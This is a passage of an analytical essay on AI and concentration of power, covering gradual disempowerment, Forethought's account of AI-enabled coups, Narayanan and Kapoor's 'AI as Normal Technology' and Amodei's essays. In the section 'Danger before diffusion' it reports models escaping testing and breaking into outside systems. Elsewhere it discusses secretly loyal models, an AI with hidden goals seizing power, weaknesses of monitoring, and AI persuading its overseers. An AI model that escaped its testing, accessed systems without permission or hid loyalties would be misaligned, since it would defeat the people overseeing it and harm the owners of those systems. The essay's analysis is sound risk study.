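Jedlička points out that disruptive machines have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Other people will earn their living from AI and defend it, so he thinks open conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" is possible. He also expects countries to diverge. The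 European Union's social protections might soften job losses, and China's ruling party could control how fast AI spreads, while the United States leaves more to companies.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and stop it, and reply that companies' growing wealth would help them shape policy and opinion. They also address differences between countries, arguing that if some refuse to hand power to AI, the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. Kasirzadeh's diagram of rising risk includes temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. Opposition appears in both accounts but never changes the outcome. Bales deliberately leaves out helpful reactions, such as stricter rules after a dramatic accident, to explore how things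 could go badly. That is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it can't show how likely they are.

Jedlička proposes the idea of a "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause because they expect advanced AI, whether or not it ever comes. He thinks this break could come before a technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI begins to improve explosively. Most accounts assume that society changes at that point or later. He mentions the classic example of a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. The expectation of advanced AI could speed up its development, through the self-fulfilling race that *Against Aschenbrenner* warns of, or prevent it, if frightened people stop the technology.

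A reaction counts only if it is strong enough to redirect AI, so protest or a slow regulator would not be enough. By that standard, Coxon's resignation and the bill to ban superintelligence were the right kind of reaction, but they were not yet strong enough by early December.

The idea is hard to test because almost any course of events would be compatible with it. Jedlička admits that nobody can say when such a break would happen or what form it would take, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The instability models are also weak at predicting dates, but they at least rank countries by risk.

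### When resistance can still work

The best reply to Jedlička is that AI removes the leverage that resistance depends on. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a mutiny is possible only if the army still has human soldiers. Drago and Laine apply this to revolts like Oman's. They expect a ruler with advanced AI to spot nearly every serious threat, and think cheap autonomous drones might make an armed uprising hopeless.

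A simple model with invented numbers shows when this reply holds. If AI does a share *a* of essential work, people still do 1 − *a*. We assume that public alarm equals *a*, that people's leverage equals 1 − *a*, and that the pressure they can put on a government is alarm times leverage, or *a*(1 − *a*). To include Jedlička's point, we add 0.2 to alarm, up to a maximum of 1, when people expect further losses.

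| Share of work AI does | Pressure if people react only to losses | Pressure if they also react to expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If a government changes course when pressure reaches 0.2, people who react only to losses can succeed while AI does between 28% and 72% of the work. People who also react to expected losses can succeed from the start until AI does 80% of the work. Reacting to expected losses therefore matters most early on and makes almost no difference once AI does nearly all the work.

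The reply holds only late in the loss of human influence. It does not hold yet in the rich democracies, where governments still get most of their revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and people still staff the armies and police forces. It would hold sooner in an autocracy, where people have less leverage to begin with.

Alarm may also come later than the model assumes. Kulveit and colleagues present a projection in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. People might then feel prosperous while they have the most leverage, and become frightened only when they have little left. However, the last workers whom AI can't replace may be more powerful than their numbers suggest, just as a few hundred train drivers can bring a city to a halt.

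The order of automation probably matters as much as its speed. If companies automate offices long before governments automate their security forces, unemployed people may still find soldiers and police on their side. If the security forces are automated first, people could lose that support while most of them still have jobs, and a small group could also find it easier to seize power deliberately. A law requiring soldiers and police to be human, passed while voters still had leverage, would help them keep some of it. But that law would come under pressure if a rival automated its own army.

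## AI-enabled coups: a few people seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. The three researchers worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Such a takeover would be planned, whereas in accounts of gradual disempowerment people lose their leverage without anyone planning it. Davidson had mainly studied how fast AI might improve before turning to coups (Filan 2025, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*).

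The argument is about AI that is better than the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI existed in 2025.

### The need for cooperation

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned, and the next official in line carried out the order. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got in and voted against the decree within hours. A colonel testified in February 2025 that he had received an order from his commander to drag lawmakers out, and had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the assembly.

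Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove this check:

- **Open loyalty.** An army or government could replace its staff with AI systems that obey its leader. Leaders have real authority, so it is hard to specify when a system should disobey them, and a war could rush the decision.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who controls AI development could have systems trained to serve that person while appearing to serve everyone. Those systems could then pass the loyalty on to the models they help to build.
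- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have much better AI than anyone else, and use it for strategy, propaganda or cyberattacks.

Each of these makes the others more likely. For example, a chief executive who replaces human researchers with obedient AI has fewer witnesses, and outsiders with weaker AI may not be able to detect a secret loyalty.

Exclusive access depends on how far ahead one project gets. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall as costs rise, and thinks governments may merge them for security. But it also notes that over twenty groups have trained models near the top of the cost range since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. The leading American companies were at most about two months apart in 2025, which seems too small a lead for anyone to seize a country. However, Davidson gives a 40% chance that the first four months after AI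 takes over AI research would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. At that pace, a one-month lead would equal nine months of progress at recent rates.

Precautions can also leave fewer people with access to powerful tools. For example, the National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave further cryptography research to a small team, presumably to stop dangerous findings from spreading.

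### Proposed safeguards

Most of the safeguards Forethought proposes would stop any one person from controlling too much AI. Companies would train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. They would also log how staff use the strongest models and share those models' abilities with several independent groups. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and arrange its command so that no individual could direct enough of it to stage a coup.

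Outside auditors would check for secret loyalties, but they need more than the finished model to do so. In an experiment Forethought cites, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might be strong enough to remove the safeguards first. Forethought replies that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy chance came up. The second claim is plausible but hard to test.

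Anthropic has since adopted a rule of this kind. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, it tells them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. A model trained on this rule might still not follow it if a president's lawyers insisted that a takeover was legal.

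### The opportunity and the decision

Under the sorting test, the seizure of power fits the great-actor model, because another president or chief executive with the same AI might not seize power. The opportunity to seize it is structural, because AI can replace staff and competition pushes armies and companies to use AI, whoever leads them. The argument also has a trend-collision premise, since the safeguards must be in place before AI can help with a coup.

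Removing opportunities to seize power can reduce the risk of a coup further than choosing leaders carefully can. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of leaders who could seize power would do so. If only one leader ever has the chance, the risk is 5%. If twenty leaders have it and decide independently, the chance that at least one seizes power is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Choosing leaders more carefully, so that only 2.5% would do it, reduces this to 40%, and so does halving the number of leaders who have the chance. Removing the opportunity altogether reduces the risk to zero, which no method of choosing leaders can do.

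The structural half of the argument therefore supports most of the conclusion if the opportunity lasts or keeps coming back. If the opportunity exists for a few months at a single company, the character of a handful of people decides the outcome, as it does with the committee in *AI 2027*. Character would also matter a lot after a successful coup. Jones and Olken found that individual leaders had the largest effects where nobody could restrain them, and a ruler who needed no human supporters would be less restrained than any autocrat in their data.

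### How soldiers choose a side

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied what decides the outcome once a coup has begun. He used 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh argues that coups are coordination games, in which officers try to join the side they expect other officers to join. Earlier writers had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, in which officers back the side they prefer.

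The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They wanted to protect themselves and their men by siding with the winner. This explains why plotters rush to seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won, and why coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers.

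The theory also explains how small forces can win. Forethought cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) by 60 soldiers and a 1981 coup in Ghana by ten. These plotters needed everyone else to stay out of the way much more than they needed active help.

Sutton, another reviewer, praises Singh's data, but Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, thinks some of Singh's conclusions go too far. Seven of Singh's eight case studies are from Ghana, and his data leave out the many coups before 1950. Orbach argues that beliefs mattered in Japan in 1936, when a revolt by junior officers failed because the emperor, whom they considered divine, opposed it. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a major television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. In Benin in December 2025, soldiers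 likewise announced on state television that they had removed the president, but loyal troops defeated them with Nigerian help.

If Singh is broadly right, AI could make a coup easier long before it replaces a whole army. Suppose a coup succeeds once half of the army's strength supports it, and AI that obeys the plotter makes up a share *a* of the army's total strength. The plotter then needs only (0.5 − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of the human forces. This is 50% with no such AI, 38% if the AI's share is a fifth, and 17% if it is two-fifths. Officers who know this will also expect the plotter to win, which should lead more of them to join.

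### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011) introduced a widely used list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and have kept it up to date. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Hindu reports that 244 of the 490 attempts on the list by July 2023 had succeeded by that standard.

According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, coup attempts have become rarer since the 1970s, when there were around a dozen a year and about half succeeded. The Hindu counts 22 in the 2010s and 14 from 2020 to July 2023, a rise from about two a year to four. The Institute counts four or five a year after 2010, so the size of the recent rise depends partly on which count is used.

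Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* reports that only one coup succeeded between 2015 and 2019, in Zimbabwe. Powell suggests that plotters have since learned that other countries will do little to stop them. Index on Censorship's *Africa’s appetite for coups grows as military leaders strengthen their grip* (2025) reports that eight of the 13 attempts in Africa from 2021 to 2023 succeeded. This 62% success rate is only weak evidence that coups have become easier, because if each attempt had a 50% chance, at least eight of 13 would succeed 29% of the time. Soldiers also took power in Madagascar in October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau that November.

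These figures cover only some of the cases that worry Forethought. Powell and Thyne count attempts to remove the sitting executive "by the military or other elites within the state apparatus". That excludes a president who uses AI to shut down the legislature, because the president is already the sitting executive, and the head of a private AI company, who is outside the state. Their list can therefore provide a base rate for coups by generals, but not for these other cases.

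### Forecasting rare events

Besides its instability model, the Political Instability Task Force funded forecasts of coups. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, forecast when a leader would lose or gain power outside the normal rules, through a coup, revolt or assassination. They estimated separately whether a country was at risk and when a change would come because, as Beger points out, structural models are poor at predicting timing.

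In data from March 2001 to March 2014, 44 of 25,748 country-months had an irregular change, or about one in 585. The table shows what happens if forecasters warn whenever the estimated monthly risk passes a threshold.

| | Threshold of 0.43% | Threshold of 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a warning | 22 | 4 |
| Changes without a warning | 22 | 40 |
| False alarms | 2,199 | 77 |
| Share of warnings right about the month | 1% | 5% |
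| Share of warnings within six months of a change | 4% | 52% |

At the lower threshold, the model gives a false alarm in 8.6% of quiet months, but there are so many quiet months that it gives 100 false alarms for every correct warning. A higher threshold removes most of the false alarms but misses 40 of the 44 changes. Beger and colleagues report 98.8% accuracy at the lower threshold, though their counts give 91.4%. Always predicting "no change" would be 99.8% accurate.

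Safeguards that rely on monitoring have the same problem. Suppose one in a million sessions at an AI company involves an attempt to insert a secret loyalty. A monitor that catches 99% of such attempts and wrongly flags one innocent session in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Reviewers who had found nothing in the first 900 alarms might check the rest less carefully.

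Forecasters have had some success. After the Thai army seized power in May 2014, Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) pointed out that the team had ranked Thailand fourth in the world for April to September, with a 9% chance of an irregular change. A later version of their report ranks it fifth, at 6%. Beger called the 9% forecast 50 times the base rate, but he was comparing a six-month forecast with a monthly rate. The six-month base rate is about 1%, so the forecast was about nine times as high, which is still useful.

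Ward and Beger (2017), in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, report that their team issued six-month forecasts every month during 2015, no more than two weeks into each period. Burkina Faso ranked highest for January to June, at 5.8%. Its coup came in September and collapsed after a week. Yemen had ranked third in the mid-2014 forecasts, at 10%, but was not among the top seven in Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015). In January 2015, rebels seized Yemen's presidential palace and the president resigned, though he later withdrew his resignation.

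The team's monthly forecasts left out the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies. Even a model that included it would have no examples of coups carried out with AI.

### Who would still have to cooperate

Forethought can object that every coup on record required people to cooperate. Officers in Singh's account hesitate because they fear being on the losing side, but a machine that obeys one person would not hesitate for that reason. Coups are rare in rich democracies partly because soldiers refuse to take part, so their rarity would offer little reassurance if machines replaced the soldiers. The objection is sound for a fully automated army, but armies in 2026 still rely on people, and for them the record remains the best guide. If the record stops applying, there will also be no base rate for how often AI-enabled coups succeed.

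One reply to the objection is that a plotter would need new kinds of cooperation. AI systems might refuse, the people who run the data centres could shut them down, and suppliers could cut off access. How much protection this gives depends on how independent these parties are. If each of 100 officers independently has a 20% chance of resisting a coup, somebody will almost certainly resist. If 100 copies of one AI model replace them, with the same 20% chance of resisting but all making the same choice, there is an 80% chance that none resists. With three independently built models, that falls to 51%, which supports Forethought's advice to use several suppliers. The comparison overstates the protection that officers provide, because they watch one another and are far from independent.

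A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Forethought accepts that an AI with hidden goals might help with a coup and later take power itself. Dismissing everyone able to check the AI would make that easier, and the risk might deter a careful plotter.

Suppliers have already tested their power to refuse. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, an order the company challenged in court. Within hours of the order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Like Nixon in 1973, the government could turn to someone else when refused. But OpenAI said that its agreement contained similar limits, and if OpenAI enforces them, the Pentagon will not have obtained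 everything it asked for by changing suppliers.

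## AI as Normal Technology: slow adoption gives institutions time

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how a customer may use a model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think decisions of this kind matter more than how capable the models become. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They expect its economic effects to take decades and think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. Their analysis excludes military AI, so their optimism does not cover armies that replace soldiers with machines.

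### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on research into how earlier inventions spread. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, people starting to use those products, and wider diffusion as organisations and laws change. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
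| Invention | Large language models | Computing power and new ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Learning new habits |
| Diffusion | Highly personalised software | Changing organisations, rules and laws |

Fast progress at one stage doesn't necessarily speed up the next. In a few hours of playing against itself, AlphaZero became better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving supplies better data. But this process took over two decades, because a crash does far more harm than a lost game.

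Driverless cars still faced the limits in 2026. Fortune reported in November that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week and, by the company's own analysis, had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California still barred them from freeways that month, after several drove into a construction closure.

However, a risky use can spread before anyone has checked it properly. The software company Epic supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers, whose study Narayanan and Kapoor cite, tested it at one hospital system in 2021 and found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

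### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

If AI spreads over decades, many problems will probably appear while few people depend on the systems that cause them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in a few hands.

Some resilience measures, such as accident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger cyber defences, would help whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. Others involve trade-offs. If companies release models openly, more defenders can use them and fewer systems share the same flaw, but nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous. Licensing a few developers would make a superintelligence easier to monitor, but would also concentrate power, which is one of the conditions for the coups that Forethought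 describes.

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to settle such trade-offs by estimating the probability of catastrophe, because they see no useful set of past cases to compare AI with. Yet they base their forecast of slow diffusion on a comparison with past general-purpose technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to inferring from "impacts arrive gradually" that "this is continuous with past technologies". The comparison seems reasonable for a hospital buying software, but much less certain for an AI system that can make its own plans.

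### The structural premises

The premise that organisations and law limit the speed of diffusion is structural under the sorting test. With different people running the AI companies, hospitals would still fear malpractice suits and have to retrain their staff. Releasing a better model two years earlier would not make hospitals trust it two years earlier. But the premise could fail if governments removed liability, or if every organisation that waited lost out to competitors. In *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, an interviewer asked whether the race with China might override the usual limits on adoption. Narayanan answered that it was "absolutely something to worry about".

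The argument also depends on institutions using the time they gain. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a "pacing problem", in which regulators fall behind technology, and offer resilience as part of the solution. But governments have to pass and fund resilience measures too, and a slow legislature can be late with them.

### Electrification

The essay's main evidence that diffusion takes decades is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half.

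The delay arose because existing factories were built for steam power. One large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. But few owners would scrap an old factory that still made money. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David linked about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

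The case is good evidence that a powerful technology can be available for decades before it has much effect. It is weaker evidence about how long AI will take, because an office can replace its software much faster than a manufacturer can replace a factory.

### Use of AI in 2026

Several sources from 2026 measure different parts of AI's diffusion. In December, Fortune reported Census Bureau survey figures on businesses. Gallup surveyed employees in the third quarter, and McKinsey asked companies about profits for "The state of AI in 2026". In September, OpenAI announced how many users it had. In November, Axios covered a report on white-collar employment by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US.

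| What the figure measures | Source | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI | Census Bureau | 25%, and over 60% in computing and publishing | How much work AI does in each |
| US employees who use AI at work | Gallup | 53% at least a few times a year, 16% daily | What they use it for |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | McKinsey | 37%, unchanged | How large the effect is |
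| People who use OpenAI's products each week | OpenAI | 1.2 billion | How long they use them, and for what |
| White-collar jobs, compared with the pre-pandemic trend | Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | 1.5 million fewer | The cause |

Access to AI has spread very fast. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and the number of people using OpenAI's products has since grown twelvefold. A quarter of American businesses were using AI four years after ChatGPT's release, while electric motors provided less than a twentieth of factory power 17 years after Edison's power station opened. These last two figures are hard to compare, because a firm counts as using AI even if only one employee drafts emails with a chatbot, whereas David's figure for electric motors measures their share of factory power.

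Measures of deeper use give more support to Narayanan and Kapoor. Fewer than a third of the employees who use AI at work use it daily, and most companies report no effect on profit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) drew the same distinction between use and deeper use with older data. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, less than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel told other historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

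The employment figures are harder to interpret. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report mentions AI as a possible cause. But in April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and could do few office jobs, so something else probably started the decline. Interest rates had risen sharply, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI may still have contributed later. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and a firm can leave a post empty without redesigning anything.

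Together, the figures support the claim that AI is diffusing slowly in the sense that matters to Narayanan and Kapoor, which is how far organisations have changed. But the figures cover how organisations have used the models available so far, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast models improve.

### Why slow diffusion doesn't mean adequate governance

Readers easily confuse the claim that AI spreads slowly with the claim that governments can cope with it. A reviewer for Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship, takes Narayanan and Kapoor to mean that laws against catastrophic AI would be premature, since so much innovation and diffusion must come first. This reading is partly unfair, because they recommend several laws, including transparency requirements. Slow progress also wouldn't show that such laws are premature, since a law can take as long to pass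 as the technology takes to arrive.

A simple model shows how much depends on the speed of the response. Suppose the use of a harmful product grows steadily from nobody to everybody over *D* years, and harm is proportional to use. A law ends the harm after *L* years, where *L* is no longer than *D*. The total harm, counted in years of universal use, is then

*L*²/(2*D*).

If the product takes 10 years to spread and the law takes 5, the total is 1.25. If the product takes 40 years, the total is still 1.25 when the law takes 10, but rises to 5 when the law takes 20. So diffusion that is four times slower does not lower the total if legislators take twice as long to act. They might well do so, because slow problems produce fewer of the sudden events that Thomas Birkland found can push an issue onto the agenda.

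Narayanan and Kapoor give steamboats as one example of an industry where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation stopped them. Boilers were exploding on American rivers by 1816. Congress passed a weak law in 1838, but by 1848 explosions had killed more than 2,000 people. An effective law, with inspectors and licensed engineers, came only in 1852. Regulation eventually worked because the country could survive each accident and learn from it, which would not be true of an accident that killed everyone.

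Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. They expect some uses of AI to resemble social media and others to resemble aviation, where blame is clearer and standards are strict. They point out that American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens. These numbers show that legislators are paying attention, but they don't measure the quality of the laws.

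In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI even if its goals are wrong, by auditing it, monitoring it, limiting its permissions and building in automatic shutdowns. Adoption surveys don't measure whether those controls work.

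### Danger before diffusion

A model can be dangerous before it has any customers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from testing and got into systems whose owners had not adopted the models. Hospitals and banks can slow a technology's spread by not buying it, but that doesn't protect them from a model that breaks into their systems. The two companies also reported weaknesses in cryptography to the government, and they knew about these weaknesses before any product used them.

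The usual obstacles to adoption are also weakest in AI research. A laboratory needs no licence to use an unreleased model in its own research, and it has no patients who might sue. Its staff know the technology well and have strong reasons to try it.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim in May that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. Salvaggio is wary of METR's estimate of how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's progress, because Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. The estimate is uncertain, but even if the true effect were half as large, it would have happened without other organisations changing how they use AI.

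Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. A model that redesigns itself still cannot run a drug trial faster or give itself authority over a bank. This is a good reply when the worry is about economic growth or about systems that stay within their permissions. It is much less reassuring about a system that takes access it wasn't given, which is why they want strong defences around power grids and other critical systems. The safety argument therefore needs a trend-collision premise that the economic argument doesn't, namely that these defences will be ready before such a system is.

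### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

Narayanan and Kapoor made their first, small revisions in the September 2025 guide. They wrote that they should have recommended resilience against diffuse harms as well as possible catastrophes. They also restated their thesis as a claim about the long causal chain between a model's abilities and its effects on society. They thought the thesis, if wrong, was more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

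Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates with other AI at least as well as top humans. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI solely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world.

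They also agreed that companies should be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors test their models, and that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems. Both sides said that rapidly improving AI in secret is dangerous and potentially catastrophic, whether or not it leads to superintelligence. This is an important concession from Narayanan and Kapoor, because secret improvement happens during development, the stage they had considered less important.

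In November 2025 everyone who signed agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* team abandoned that view in its November 2026 update. Narayanan and Kapoor have moved much less, but they have changed their emphasis. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

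In September Narayanan still thought people would remain essential even if AI did every task that anyone can specify, because someone has to do the hard-to-define work between tasks. He added that this human bottleneck keeps people in control, and that a fully closed loop of AI improving AI could break it. He called such a loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. In 2025 he and Kapoor had approved of regulators who concentrated on how people use AI, with exceptions only for rules such as transparency requirements.

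In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure both the pace of AI diffusion and progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues also write that institutions provide stability but "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose." The argument from slow adoption assumes that institutions will use the extra time well, but on this account people still have to make that happen.

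Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. This became doubtful in June 2026, when researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People often give to charity willingly, so the study only partly tests the prediction. But the prediction matters for safety, because human oversight is less effective if the AI can persuade the overseer.

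### Agents that need less reorganisation

The strongest reply to the argument from electrification is that a capable AI agent may fit into organisations as they are. It can read the manuals, use the software employees already use, and ask a colleague when something is unclear, much as a new remote worker would. It could even do part of the reorganising, by connecting old databases or writing new procedures, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Strong AGI, as the joint statement defines it, would do all this better than people.

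In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) also answers the point that much of what organisations know isn't written down. The post argues that a company can pay people to let it record their work, then train the next model on the recordings. If AI can do everything people do, including managing other AI, people no longer slow down the work between tasks.

New firms could also spread AI without any old firm changing. Manufacturers building new factories could electrify them properly from the start, while their rivals kept the old shafts. A new accountancy firm made up mostly of AI agents would have no old habits to break and could take clients from established firms. The first signs from consumers are mixed. Meta's chief executive said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and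 a half. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standards, that figure measures how many people tried the agent, not how much they let it do.

Software engineering is the best available test, because code is already digital and a program can check much of it automatically. According to Narayanan, AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams, but they release software only moderately faster and the benefits to users remain unclear. If little has changed where agents need the least reorganisation, hospitals and courts should change even more slowly. But this is his own interpretation of about a year of experience with models that still needed people to direct them. Unger and Narayanan (2026) add in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that developers can choose to build AI that helps teams instead of replacing them, so the amount of reorganisation depends partly on how they design it.

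Legal limits should last longer than organisational ones. A medical board can require a doctor's signature however capable the agent is, and a new firm needs a licence just as an established one does. But a signature protects patients only if the doctor reads what the agent wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that where a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, that person will usually approve them without proper checks, or the organisation will lose out to a less safe competitor.

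## Dario Amodei's essays: democracies steer AI towards a good outcome

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to transform science far sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but like them he is an optimist. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what could go right, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes what could go wrong and how to prevent it. He argues that AI will bring huge scientific gains almost by default, but that freedom will survive only if democratic governments and leading companies choose well.

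Both essays start from "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In January 2026 Amodei thought it might be only one or two years away.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things limit progress. Experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He still expects large gains in biology, where he thinks roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and often years later than they could have. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei infers that talent is the main limit.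 He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries ten times as often, so 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10.

A tenfold speed-up is hard to achieve if part of the work cannot go faster. Suppose a share *f* of a project's time is fixed and AI does the rest *k* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*).

If *f* is 30%, this can never exceed 3.3, however clever the AI is. New drugs typically take ten years or more to reach patients, and clinical trials take up much of that time.

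Amodei replies that AI could run many projects in parallel, so ten times as many drugs might arrive each year even if each one took as long as before. He also argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months because they worked very well. His forecast depends on both replies, because a drug that still took ten years would miss the whole period he describes. He is less confident about the economies of poor countries, and calls growth of 20% a year there a "dream scenario".

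### Political success depends on choices

Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy by itself. In 2024 he warned that it would probably improve propaganda and surveillance, which help autocrats. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its own chip supply, keeps chips from its adversaries and gains a military lead. It would then share AI's benefits with countries that support it. He thought AI might favour democracy everywhere if this coalition controlled the best systems, because healthier and better-educated people tend to want democracy, and dissidents could use AI that no dictator could block.

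In the January essay, Amodei trusts the coalition less. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI but to rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens. He fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control AI companies, or that voluntary safety measures are enough without laws.

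| Premise | What would make it fail | Model |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up biology about tenfold | Experiments and trials that stay slow | Extended trend, close to structural |
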